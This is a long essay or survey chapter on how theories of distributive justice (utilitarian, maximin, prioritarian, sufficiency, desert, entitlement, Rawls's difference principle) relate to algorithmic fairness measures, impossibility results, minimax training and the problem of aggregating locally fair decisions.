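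The main difficulty is deciding where to put the line and what to do about people on either side of it. With a line of 15, the agency would choose C. With a line of 20, no design passes, and the result depends on how the agency measures failure. If it counts the people below the line, A, B and C are tied at ten, and the tie-break selects A, which leaves those ten people poorest. If it adds up their shortfalls, the totals are 100, 60 and 40, so it would choose C. Counting people makes sense for a medicine that cures nobody at half a dose, but it makes little sense for income, because someone on 16 is clearly better off than someone on 10 even if neither has enough.

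**Priority to the worse off.** This rule selects the design with the largest g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ), where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave, meaning that it always rises but rises more slowly as x grows. An extra thousand then counts for more when it goes to someone with less. Parfit supported this view with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to the city, where a seriously ill child could get treatment, or to the suburbs, which would suit a healthy child better. Parfit put the children's wellbeing at 20 for the healthy child and 10 for the ill one in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburbs. The suburbs have the higher total, but we might still think the family should choose the city. Parfit's explanation was that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of inequality. He compared this to people at high altitudes, who would find it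 harder to breathe even if nobody lived lower down.

### Priority needs a number

"Priority" determines very little until someone chooses g. If g(x) is log(x), the agency should build A, which scores 329.1 against 328.4 for B and 325.1 for C. If g(x) is −1/x, it should build B, and if g(x) is −1/x³, it should build C. The choice in Parfit's own example also depends on g, since the family should move to the suburbs with log(x) but should narrowly prefer the city with −1/x.

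These functions differ in how strongly they favour the poor. With log(x), a small gain for someone on 10 counts 3.5 times as much as the same gain for someone on 35. With −1/x it counts about 12 times as much, and with −1/x³ about 150 times. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) treats maximin as the extreme case, where the worst-off group has infinite weight. So a team that says it gives priority to the worse off, without saying how much, could defend any of the first three designs.

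One way to choose the weights is to infer them from what an agency already does. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) describes a method that estimates what weights on each kind of household would explain the order in which a programme serves them. An agency might learn that in practice it values gains to rural families at half the rate of gains to urban ones. This would be useful to know, but it would only show what past officials valued, and some of the pattern might come from their mistakes.

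The function log(x) could also describe how much wellbeing people get from money, rather than moral priority, since an extra thousand usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A utilitarian who believed this would add up the same numbers as a prioritarian and also choose A, so nobody could distinguish the two using income figures alone. Utilitarians make different assumptions about what people get out of goods, which helps explain why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they have recommended everything from extensive state intervention to laissez-faire capitalism.

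The main utilitarian objection to priority concerns risk. Suppose two trainees could enter a scheme where a coin toss leaves one on 80 and the other on 20, or a scheme where both are certain to get 45. The coin toss gives each an expected income of 50, so both will prefer it if that is all they go by. An agency that uses log(x) would override them and choose 45 for both. Prioritarians can answer that what matters is how people actually end up. This seems a good answer here, because the agency knows in advance that the coin toss will leave someone on 20.

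### Desert and entitlement

Neither a desert theorist nor a libertarian can choose a design from the table, because both need to know how people came to have what they have.

A desert rule minimises |x₁ − d₁| + … + |xₙ − dₙ|, where dᵢ is what person i deserves. Most modern versions base desert on the value of people's work, the effort they put in or the burdens they bear. The best argument for the rule is that it treats people as responsible for what they do. But the table has no column for d. If the top 60 people earned their places by studying at night after work, a desert theorist might defend A. If they just live near the best colleges, and the bottom ten worked equally hard, A is undeserved, even though the incomes are the same.

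The main objection is that luck affects what people contribute, and probably how hard they are able to try. An attendance record can't show whether someone missed classes through laziness or because she had no childcare. People also disagree about the basis of desert. To illustrate the rule for jobseekers, Kuppler and colleagues suggest supporting either the people who have contributed most to public welfare or historically marginalised groups. Those policies could give the places to very different people.

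Entitlement is the libertarian view that justice requires no pattern of distribution. Nozick's version is recursive: a person is entitled to a holding if and only if she justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it in a just transfer from someone entitled to it. In *Distributive Justice*, Nozick objected even to the phrase in his title, because "there is no central distribution" for anyone to correct. This is a fair description of a market, but an employment agency does distribute things, so a libertarian would ask where it got the money. A strict libertarian would reject all four designs if the state taxed people to pay for the programme, but would let a charity that paid for it with donations choose any of them.

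Nozick argues that people own themselves and therefore own what they earn by using their talents in free exchange. His argument is weakest in explaining how anyone first came to own land and other natural things. In his view, taking something was legitimate if it left nobody worse off than before. Suppose a man takes over a public beach, hires a lifeguard and charges a dollar for entry. By this test he does nothing wrong as long as visitors value the lifeguard at a dollar, even if someone else would have provided the same service for 50 cents.

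Much existing property also has theft or conquest somewhere in its history, and nobody could trace it all. Nozick accepted that people therefore can't use his theory to condemn a particular welfare scheme without showing that past injustice doesn't justify it. He suggested that something like the difference principle might be the best rough way to put past injustice right. So a consistent libertarian could choose C.

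### Design research beyond Rawls

Computer scientists who turn theories of justice into code have often started with Rawls. Researchers who study how people use and design technology have drawn on a wider range of ideas, as Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka's map of conceptions of justice shows. The philosopher Matti Häyry first developed the map. In its terms, the six conceptions behind the COMPAS redesigns are capitalism, socialism, fundamental rights, utilitarianism, communitarianism and social justice. They differ on which goods are owed, to whom, and on what basis. Rawls appears under fundamental rights, mainly because of his equal basic liberties. "Social justice" here means the view that starts from the claims of marginalised groups, which draws more on Young and Fraser than on Rawls.

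Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka apply the map to community groups that buy and share out food through an online tool. One member, a pizza-maker, switched from organic to ordinary flour to save money. On the capitalist view, the market is working as it should. A utilitarian would weigh the harm to the environment against the harm of pricing some members out. A communitarian would ask what the members regard as good food. Some groups charged richer members more to subsidise poorer ones, which fits the socialist principle of distribution by need. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka argue that the groups' recurring arguments about cost were partly unnamed conflicts between these conceptions.

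They also examine *Robots for Social Justice*, a set of guidelines for engineers. It gives detailed advice about which communities to work with. Its definition of social justice refers to equitable distribution, but it does not specify a basis for distributing anything. A team that relied on it would have no way to choose among the four training designs.

The map is less precise about distribution than the formulas. It puts utilitarianism among the conceptions based on need, yet the greatest total selects A, which leaves the neediest people with the least. The map is more useful for challenging the table's assumptions. On the social justice view, the jobseekers should help decide whether income is the right measure. Some might care more about regular hours, or about work they can do with a bad back.

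### What a team would have to find out

Hertweck and colleagues distinguish equality and sufficiency, which an auditor can check by looking at what people actually received, from maximin, priority and the greatest total, for which she also has to know what people would have received under the alternatives. An outsider who sees only design B in operation could confirm that everyone has at least 13, but couldn't tell that C would have raised the lowest income to 16.

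| Rule | Data a team would need |
|---|---|
| Greatest total | A forecast of everyone's income under each design. If the currency is welfare, also evidence of how much wellbeing different people get from income |
| Maximin | Forecasts for the people who would end up lowest under each design, including small groups that are rare in the records |
| Priority | The same forecasts as for the greatest total, and a defensible choice of g |
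| Sufficiency | The cost of meeting basic needs, and the number of people below that line and how far below it they are |
| Strict equality | Everyone's actual income |
| Desert | An agreed basis for desert, and records of work, effort or costs that separate choice from luck |
| Entitlement | Who paid for the programme and whether they consented, and the history of the property involved |

Forecasts of what each design would do for people are the hardest to get, because each person either takes a course or doesn't, and nobody observes both outcomes. Many agencies avoid the problem by using old records to predict only how badly each person would do without help, then serving those at highest risk first. This is close to giving priority to the worse off, but it can give places to people the course can't help.

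*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) tested this shortcut with data from five randomised trials, including an American job-training programme from the 1970s. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but benefits varied widely among people with similar risk. Sharma and Wilder then simulated an accurate model of benefits by giving it part of the outcomes in advance. Choosing the people with the largest predicted benefits worked much better than choosing those at highest risk. This was usually still true when they gave extra weight to the worse off or deliberately biased the data.

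The simulation shows how valuable good predictions would be, but not that an agency could make them. In most of the trials, the information researchers had collected wasn't enough to predict who would benefit. Sharma and Wilder also tested weighted totals and the product of people's utilities, but not maximin, so the result may not hold for an agency that cares only about the very worst-off. For the other rules that depend on forecasts, the result suggests that an agency should pay to find out whom its courses help before spending more on predicting who will be unemployed.

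## Distributive justice and statistical measures of fairness

An agency that follows maximin has to forecast how people would fare under designs it never builds. Engineers usually check a model for fairness by computing group fairness measures, which is much easier. A model can rarely satisfy all of these measures at once, so some researchers have used theories of justice to help choose one. Others doubt that the measures capture distributive justice at all.

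### Four measures

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans. A is the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if they would default, and D is 1 if the bank approves the loan and 0 if it refuses. The expression P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the probability of approval for people in group a who would repay. Each statistical measure of fairness requires some probability to be the same for any two groups, a and b.

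- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). The bank approves the same share of each group.
- Equal true positive rates means P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). People who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group.
- Equalised odds adds a second condition, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b). People who would default also have the same chance of approval, which is known as the false positive rate.
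- Equal precision requires P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). The same share of approved borrowers repays in each group. Calibration makes a similar demand at every score the model gives.

People who favour demographic parity usually think that the groups don't really differ in anything relevant, so a gap in approvals must come from bad data or past injustice. American guidelines on hiring from 1978 contain a loose version of demographic parity. If an employer hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another, it may be liable for discrimination. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish between groups having the same innate potential and having the same abilities now. Bad schools can leave groups with equal potential but unequal abilities. Hertweck and colleagues argue that demographic parity isn't always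 right, even when injustice or poor measurement caused the gap.

Equal true positive rates reflect the idea that people who qualify should have the same chance of approval whatever their group. This measure was proposed under the name "equality of opportunity". Equalised odds extends the idea to people who don't qualify, so that no group gains or loses more from the model's mistakes. Equal precision reflects the idea that people who are approved should be equally likely to qualify, whatever their group.

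### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a model decides loan applications from two groups of 100 people each. In the first group, 50 would repay, and in the second, 20 would. In both groups, the model approves 80 percent of those who would repay, and 80 percent of those it approves do repay.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would default | 50 | 80 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
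| Approved, would default | 10 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The model has equal true positive rates and equal precision across the two groups, but it fails demographic parity and equalised odds. At 80 percent precision, one approved applicant defaults for every four who repay. The first group has more people who repay, so it also has more mistaken approvals, 10 compared with 4. It has fewer defaulters in total, so the model approves a much larger share of them.

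Fixing one measure makes another worse. The bank could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20 percent by approving 12 more people who would default, but precision in that group would fall to 50 percent. It could also approve 50 people from each group, but at least 30 of the second group's loans would then go to people who can't repay them.

The moral significance of the 20 and 5 percent error rates depends on what the model is used for. A loan that someone can't repay might benefit or ruin them. If the model selected benefit claims for fraud investigation, honest claimants in the first group would be four times as likely to be investigated as those in the second.

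Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They consider models that give each person a score between 0 and 1, and three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who would repay have the same average score in each group.
3. People who would default have the same average score in each group.

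A model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each would repay.

For the core of the proof, let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay. The second and third conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people who would repay. In the example, this gives 50x + 50y = 50 for the first group and 80x + 20y = 20 for the second. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If 50 people in each group would repay, the two equations would be identical and there would be many other solutions.

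Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result applies to any way of producing scores, including a human official's judgement. It doesn't rule out equalised odds by itself, which a bank can achieve if it gives up calibration. (If we ask for equal precision instead of full calibration, a model that never approves a defaulter also escapes the conflict, even if it misses some people who would repay.)

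The dispute over COMPAS fits this pattern. ProPublica objected that the scores' error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and other analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings could be correct, and no adjustment to the scores would have satisfied both sides, because the groups had different rates of recorded reoffending and nobody can predict reoffending perfectly.

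### Equality of opportunity as a guide

One response is to choose the measure that fits what people are owed. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) does this with three versions of equality of opportunity. The formal version requires that positions be open to everyone and that applicants be judged only on relevant qualifications. In machine learning this usually means removing race or sex from the data. The Rawlsian version is the fair equality of opportunity that Gabriel applies to job sites. Luck egalitarians go further and hold that unchosen circumstances should not affect how well people do.

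An example shows how the last two differ. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the Rawlsian version, as Heidari and colleagues formalise it, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects because they have the same education. The economist John Roemer's luck-egalitarian version ranks people among others in the same circumstances, here women among women and men among men. Alice and Ben each have the most education in their group, so they should have the same prospects, and Bob may end up with a worse job than Alice.

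Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as u = a − d, where a is what the person gets and d is what they should get based only on things we can hold them accountable for. Equality of opportunity then requires that people with the same d have the same chances of each level of advantage, whatever their group. Different choices of a and d produce different statistical measures of fairness.

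| Measure | What the person is due (d) | What the person gets (a) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalised odds | Whatever matches their true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equal precision, for refusals as well as approvals | Whatever the model predicts | The true outcome | Luck-egalitarian |

The last row looks strange because it treats a prediction as a measure of what someone deserves. Heidari and colleagues defend it by pointing to drunk-driving law, which punishes equally dangerous drivers alike even though only some of them crash. Whether a driver crashes is largely luck, so the risk is a better basis for holding people accountable.

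A bank that uses equalised odds assumes that everyone who would default is equally accountable for defaulting. That assumption is doubtful for a borrower who missed payments while she was ill and then had to pay 24 percent interest. If she defaults, her record looks the same as a reckless borrower's.

On this account, the impossibility result is a clash between moral assumptions. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so we seldom have reason to demand both measures. This helps a bank that knows which assumption is right, but not when the bank and its applicants disagree, because the mathematics still prevents them from all getting what they want.

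Heidari and colleagues also show how harmful the wrong measure can be. Using data on 1,994 American communities, they trained models to predict violent crime and compared a standard method for equalising errors with one that maximised the average welfare of the worse-off group. The standard method quickly removed the gaps in errors but left the disadvantaged communities with much lower welfare. They invented the welfare formulas as an illustration, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

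Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, question whether any of these measures captures Rawls's idea. His principle is about the chance to develop one's talents from childhood, and that chance has passed by the time a bank scores an adult. Researchers who use demographic parity or equalised odds as a substitute assume that talent and motivation are spread evenly across groups, and that the model can judge people on those alone. The paper's criticism seems right, so the label "Rawlsian" in the table is too strong.

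They also interpret the formal version more generously than most critics do. On their reading, it requires a test to be equally accurate for everyone, as well as to hide irrelevant characteristics. An entrance exam that underestimates students who couldn't afford coaching fails this requirement even if the markers know nothing about them. The formal version's weakness is that it doesn't account for what happens before and after the contest. They borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society in which anyone may compete to be a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Afterwards, the winners gain experience that helps them win again.

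Khan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing by context between rewarding existing qualifications and giving people a chance to build new ones. A law firm could do some of each by drawing its interviewees by lottery from all the certified paralegals who apply. Universities should lean towards building qualifications, perhaps by ranking applicants within groups from similar backgrounds, although the theory doesn't specify how to compare the best of one group with the best of another. Khan and colleagues place lending nearer to formal equality, which rewards existing qualifications, because a bank mainly needs to know who will repay. This is surprising, since their own example of how formal equality compounds disadvantage is a borrower caught in the kind of credit spiral Pasquale described.

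### Separating the measures from distributive justice

In *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022), Kuppler and colleagues think that the debate confuses predicting a fact about people with allocating goods based on that prediction. They call predictions fair or unfair, and allocation rules just or unjust. For example, a university department might predict how much influence each researcher's publications will have. It could use the predictions to reward desert by interviewing the top tenth of job applicants, or to serve need by offering career support to the bottom tenth of its staff. The department can't settle which it should do by testing the predictions.

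A just rule can also lead to unfair decisions when it relies on unfair predictions. Suppose that people who are likely to repay deserve loans most, and a bank lends to those with the highest predicted chance of repaying. The bank's rule is just, but its decisions are unfair if the model underestimates how likely women are to repay.

Kuppler and colleagues propose that a fair model's errors should not depend on any characteristic of a person, whether or not discrimination law protects it. Public agencies often have a monopoly on what they allocate, so if an agency's model misjudged left-handed people, they would have nowhere else to go. To test this, an auditor runs a regression of the errors on everything the agency knows about people and checks how much of the variation it explains. The test can miss large differences between groups. In the loan example, the bank makes as many mistaken approvals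 as mistaken refusals in each group, so the errors cancel out and group membership by itself explains none of the variation, even though one group's false positive rate is four times the other's. Mutual information, a statistic that Kuppler and colleagues suggest as an alternative, would detect the difference.

Distributing errors is also harder to separate from distributing goods than it looks. They argue that equality of opportunity applies to goods and therefore can't tell us how to distribute errors. But a mistaken refusal denies someone a loan, so a bank that decides which errors to tolerate is also deciding who gets loans.

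In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck and colleagues keep the connection between distributive justice and statistical measures of fairness. A theory of distributive justice describes what individuals should receive. No real system delivers exactly that, and group measures check whether the deviations fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone from one small minority and a B to everyone else. The marks are close to just overall, but the unjust ones all go to the same group.

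A decision procedure can also be unbiased but unjust. A clerk who decides loans by tossing a coin shows no bias against any group, but the result is unjust if loans should go to people who can repay. In the loan example, the coin would pass demographic parity and equalised odds, with every rate at 50 percent. It would fail only on precision, which would be 50 percent in the first group and 20 percent in the second. An auditor therefore needs to test both how far individuals are from what they should get and how those gaps are spread across groups.

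This account also explains why applying a rule for individuals directly to groups can go wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* defines group fairness as the just distribution of utility among groups. The standard measures are special cases of this definition that require equality, but a team could use another rule, such as sufficiency, which requires that people have enough. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a group in which 95 percent of people have slightly too little to survive and 5 percent have a great deal. The group passes because its average is above the survival threshold, although nearly everyone in it is starving. They would instead compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold.

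This account seems the better of the two because it explains why the distribution of errors matters to justice. It also means that someone must decide which distribution is just before the measures can show deviations from it.

### From a theory to a measure

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes how an auditor could make that choice openly. She first asks what purpose the concept of fairness serves in the setting. She then picks the conception that best serves that purpose and breaks it down into things she can count.

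Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's main example is a bank that adopts Rawls's difference principle. Its auditor asks which of the model's possible results has the largest effect on the finances of the worst-off group. Simulations by Liu and colleagues suggest that it is the false positive, a loan to someone who can't afford it. When banks in the simulations equalised approval rates, they gave disadvantaged borrowers many such loans, and in a substantial number of runs the defaults did more harm than the extra credit did good. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore recommend equal false positive rates. In medical diagnosis, the most harmful error may be missing a disease, which would favour comparing false negatives. In hiring, fair equality of opportunity takes priority, so they would measure whether an applicant's social class has a causal effect on their chances of being hired.

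The simulations also support Hertweck, Heitz and Loi's doubt about demographic parity. Even if past injustice explains why one group has less money, its members may be worse off if they receive loans they can't repay.

The step from the difference principle to equal false positive rates is weaker. Rawls's principle concerns how well off the worst-off are, and equal error rates don't guarantee that they are any better off. In the loan example, the bank could equalise the rates by making 12 more unaffordable loans to the second group, which would probably leave that group poorer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want the rates to be low as well as equal, and say that if equal rates don't serve the worst-off, the bank can maximise that group's financial position directly. But the auditor would then need the forecasts that equal error rates were supposed to replace.

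The route also depends on which conception the auditor starts from, and they acknowledge that they do not defend Rawls in the bank example. In their insurance example, which comes from Baumann and Loi, the right test depends on who should share the risks. If people with similar risks should share the cost of bad luck, groups that pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, which is a form of equal precision. If everyone should share all the risks, as in many health schemes, the auditor should check how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. A car insurer that charges young drivers more could pass the first test and fail the second.

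### What a passed test shows

Failing a statistical fairness test is weak evidence of injustice. When base rates differ between groups, any calibrated but imperfect model will show some gap in error rates between them, so an auditor has to find out what caused the gap and whom it hurts.

When a model passes a statistical fairness test, one rate in the data is about the same for the groups that someone chose to compare. The data may be wrong in a way that the test can't detect. Kuppler and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses past spending on treatment to measure medical need. Poor patients spend less than rich ones who are equally ill, so the records understate their need. A model could predict spending equally well for both groups and still lead the hospital to give poor patients too little care.

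The test may also leave out what matters most to the people involved. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) treats funding rates for different groups of borrowers as a natural place to start, since a pattern of refusals reveals much more than a single refusal. But others with a stake in the lending may care more about repayment, risk or which kinds of loan get funded, and these aims can conflict.

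Some injustices don't show up in statistical measures of fairness. Khan and colleagues imagine an employer whose hiring model never sees whether applicants are disabled, but could infer it from the groups they have joined or the posts they have written on social media. Even if the model satisfied one of these measures, disabled people would have a reason to leave those groups and stop posting. On Rawls's theory, this violates their freedoms of speech and association, which take priority over equality of opportunity.

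## Difficulties in applying the difference principle to one system

Gabriel wants the designers of important AI systems to pay particular attention to the worst-off, and some engineers have tried to build this into how they train models. The mathematics is fairly simple, but a model trained this way may not satisfy the difference principle, because Rawls wrote that principle for a society's economic institutions as a whole.

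### Training for the worst-off group

Engineers usually train a model by adjusting its settings, θ, until its average loss is as low as possible. Loss is a number that rises with the model's mistakes. If one group supplies 95 percent of the records, the average can be low even when the model does badly on everyone else. Minimax training looks at each group separately. If L₁(θ) to Lₖ(θ) are the average losses in k groups, the engineers choose the θ that minimises

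max(L₁(θ), …, Lₖ(θ)).

If developers can measure how much people benefit, and not only how often the model errs, they maximise min(U₁(θ), …, Uₖ(θ)), where Uᵢ(θ) is the average benefit to group i from a model with parameters θ.

A common way to minimize the largest group loss is to give each group a weight and train the model on the weighted sum of losses, w₁L₁ + … + wₖLₖ. Engineers find the group with the largest loss, raise its weight and retrain, repeating this until the largest loss stops falling. Suppose a loan model at first misclassifies 4 percent of one group and 12 percent of another, and reweighting changes these rates to 7 and 9 percent. The new version is better by the minimax standard because the highest error rate has fallen from 12 to 9 percent. It is also better by that standard than a model that misclassifies 10 percent of both groups. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible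 AI Systems* (2022) explains that minimax algorithms rate a model by its worst group outcome and ignore the differences between groups.

In *MinMax fairness*, Barsotti and Koçer (2022) give an explicitly Rawlsian defence of this kind of training. Both worked at the Dutch bank ING, and their example is a model that decides loan applications. They think computer scientists are where political philosophers were in the mid-twentieth century, with many definitions of fairness and no compelling reason to choose one. They also object that definitions based on known groups don't help people whose disadvantage, such as a disability, may not be recorded in the data. They turn "maximise the minimum utility" into "minimise the maximum errors", and use weights to force the model to correct those errors.

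They call a model fair if it doesn't make more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. This standard differs from minimax and can require levelling down, since it favours a model that misjudges 10 percent of both groups over one that misjudges 7 percent of one group and 9 percent of the other.

Replacing utility with errors is a bigger change. A mistaken refusal may make a poor borrower lose her home and only inconvenience a rich one, but both count as one error. Barsotti and Koçer illustrate Rawls's own principle with surgeons, whose high pay can be just if it helps them do their work better and the less fortunate can get treatment. Whether the pay meets those conditions depends on hospitals, salaries and health insurance, and no error rate measures that. Hertweck and colleagues call the rule "maximin" when engineers apply it outside the context Rawls had in mind, and that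 seems the more accurate name for this kind of training.

### Risk and the people behind the veil

Barsotti and Koçer argue that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose maximin because any of them might turn out to be disadvantaged. In 2021 Ulrik Franke examined whether the original position can guide decisions about algorithms, and concluded that Rawls's argument for maximin applies to only a few of them.

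Rawls thought maximin suited the original position because the choosers there have no good estimates of the probabilities, have little need for anything above the minimum they can secure, and risk terrible outcomes if they gamble. They also can't reverse their choice. He did not think maximin was a good guide to uncertain choices in general. Franke thinks the drafters of an international convention on AI may be in a somewhat similar position to Rawls's choosers. Most software teams are not, because they make small decisions over and over and can reverse them. A horse-betting program that followed maximin would always advise against betting, so it would be useless. Franke accepts that caution makes sense in medicine or the courts, but it needn't be as extreme as maximin.

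This objection damages Barsotti and Koçer's argument, but not every argument for helping the worst-off. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) wrote that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he defended the first without relying on the second. A benefits agency could likewise say that the poorest claimants have the strongest claim to its help, without asking anyone to imagine a gamble.

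Franke also asks who should be behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls could include everyone in a society, but engineers who study a program that predicts reoffending usually include only the people it scores. The program also affects possible victims of crime, and taxpayers who pay to imprison people unnecessarily. If they are included, the worst-off person can be a woman attacked by a released offender rather than a man detained for no reason. A recruitment tool similarly affects the future colleagues of whoever gets the job, and Rawls gives no rule for deciding how many of the people affected a designer should include.

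Even when it is settled which people to count, it may be unclear which of them are the least advantaged. Franke's example is a mutual insurance company, which its customers own. Suppose each customer pays a premium of 500 to insure against a loss of 10,000, and a model wrongly rejects a few valid claims. Those customers lose 10,500, but without insurance they would have lost only 10,000. If they are the least advantaged, the difference principle would require the company to close. Franke would avoid this absurd result by excluding from the comparison anyone the model misjudges.

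That remedy is odd for an auditor, whose job is to find the model's mistakes. Larger groups seem better. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls gave priority to the average or total benefits of a group that includes more people than the strictly worst-off individuals. An auditor could compare customers' prospects before anyone knows whose claim the model will reject, and the insurance would pass the audit if wrongful rejections were rare.

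Anyone applying the difference principle to a single AI system has to choose which groups to compare. *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning* considers the principle a possible constraint on medical models, but acknowledges that who counts as worse off will often be contentious. The principle is also difficult to apply to medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that the principle regulates economic institutions among people who contribute to social cooperation, and isn't adequate for deciding the care of people with serious disabilities.

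Franke's last difficulty is that if people behind the veil know nothing about probabilities, they can't distinguish a model that makes a hundred wrongful refusals for every wrongful approval from one with the opposite ratio. Franke suggests borrowing a thinner veil from James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, whose choosers know the probabilities but not their own place. This makes the thought experiment usable for engineers but removes one of Rawls's reasons for maximin, though in his later work he put more weight on the other two.

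### When fair decisions don't add up

Even if everyone agreed on the groups, decisions that each satisfy the difference principle could still violate it when taken together. Franke (2024) raised this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*.

Suppose a committee makes awards to two students, Mira and Tom, in two rounds.

| | Mira | Tom |
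|---|---|---|
| Round 1, equal awards | 2 | 2 |
| Round 1, unequal awards | 1 | 6 |
| Round 2, equal awards | 2 | 2 |
| Round 2, unequal awards | 6 | 1 |

The lowest award is 2 under the equal option and 1 under the unequal one, so a committee following maximin chooses equality both times, and each student finishes with 4. Each would have finished with 7 if the committee had chosen the unequal awards in both rounds, so applying maximin to each round separately leaves both students worse off.

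Keeping a record of what the students already have wouldn't solve this. After an equal first round, both have 2. Unequal awards in the second would bring Mira to 8 but Tom only to 3, so a committee that applied maximin to the running totals would choose equality again and leave both with 4. To do better, it has to plan the two rounds together, which separate companies running separate models can't easily do. A committee that maximized the total wouldn't have this problem, because choosing the larger total in each round also gives the largest total overall, as long as the choice in one round doesn't change the options in the other.

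Franke's point is an instance of a more general one. Paseau and Saunders (2015) proved in *Fairness and Aggregation* that no non-trivial theory of fairness guarantees that fair distributions will add up to a fair whole. Two unfair distributions can also cancel out, as the unequal awards do here. Paseau and Saunders don't regard this as a criticism of any particular theory, and it isn't a reason to give up the difference principle, but it does mean that anyone who uses the principle must say what they are applying it to.

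The example also depends on Mira losing one round and Tom the other. If Mira lost both, the unequal awards would leave her with 2 and Tom with 12, and she would have done better under equal awards. Over ten rounds, equal awards give each student 20. Under the unequal awards, a student who wins w rounds gets 10 + 5w, so she has to win more than two rounds to get more than 20. If the committee tossed a coin each time, there would be only about a 2 percent chance that either student won fewer than two rounds and ended up with less than 20.

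Real institutions don't distribute losses at random. A borrower whose low credit score also puts off landlords and insurers may lose every round and finish with 10, half of what equal awards would have given her. Correlated disadvantage makes maximin a more sensible policy for a single system, because the people maximin protects are less likely to be winning elsewhere, but there is still no guarantee that locally fair decisions produce a fair overall result. How closely losses are correlated is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between, say, credit and film recommendations.

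*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, also uses examples and simulations to argue that applying the principle locally won't make a society fair. It suggests that taxing billionaires or paying everyone a basic income may do more. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) similarly expresses hope for collective efforts to remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions. Both papers are probably right about income. But a benefits office has to choose a model whatever the tax rate, and Gabriel's argument that later payments can't undo an eviction still applies.

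Rawls called the difference principle a macro principle, not a micro one, and exempted particular transactions from it. His candidates for satisfying it were whole economic systems, a "property-owning democracy" and liberal socialism. *Transparency as design publicity* explains the reasoning. Rawls judged institutions by the results they tend to produce, with taxation included. If the institutions are just and officials apply their rules consistently and impartially, the resulting shares are just too, so nobody has to check each decision. The paper applies this to algorithms by treating an algorithm's design goals as its principles of justice and judging its performance as a whole. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about one refused loan, but it doesn't answer Franke, because two algorithms can each perform well by maximin and still leave everyone with less than a joint plan would.

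### What an auditor of one model can conclude

The interpretation most faithful to Rawls applies the difference principle only to the whole set of institutions. An auditor who examines only one model could then never report whether it satisfies the principle. Narayanan (2025), like Gabriel, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that she should look past the model to the organisation that uses it, since a model's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Hinsch, who writes about statistical discrimination, proposes a more modest test, which requires a selection procedure to be compatible with a just overall distribution of benefits and burdens, even though it can't produce one alone. The weakness of this approach is that any vendor can blame an unjust distribution on other institutions, such as the tax system.

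Another possibility is to apply the principle to very large systems as well. Westerstrand's case for counting technology companies as part of the basic structure depends partly on their reach. The clearest example would be a national program that set every household's taxes and benefits each month. Its auditor could ask whether another design would give the poorest households better prospects, much as Rawls would ask about a tax code. She would still need forecasts about things outside the program, because landlords, for example, might raise rents in response to a higher benefit. For any smaller system, she would first have to show that it was large enough for the principle to apply.

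The remaining option is to treat maximin as a rough guide. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) accepts that Rawls's account is not meant to govern every algorithmic decision, but argues that his principles should still apply at a smaller scale because companies' actions seriously affect how society is structured. This doesn't quite follow, since a company can shape society without each of its models doing so. But companies' influence on society is a good enough reason to look at the worst-off group.

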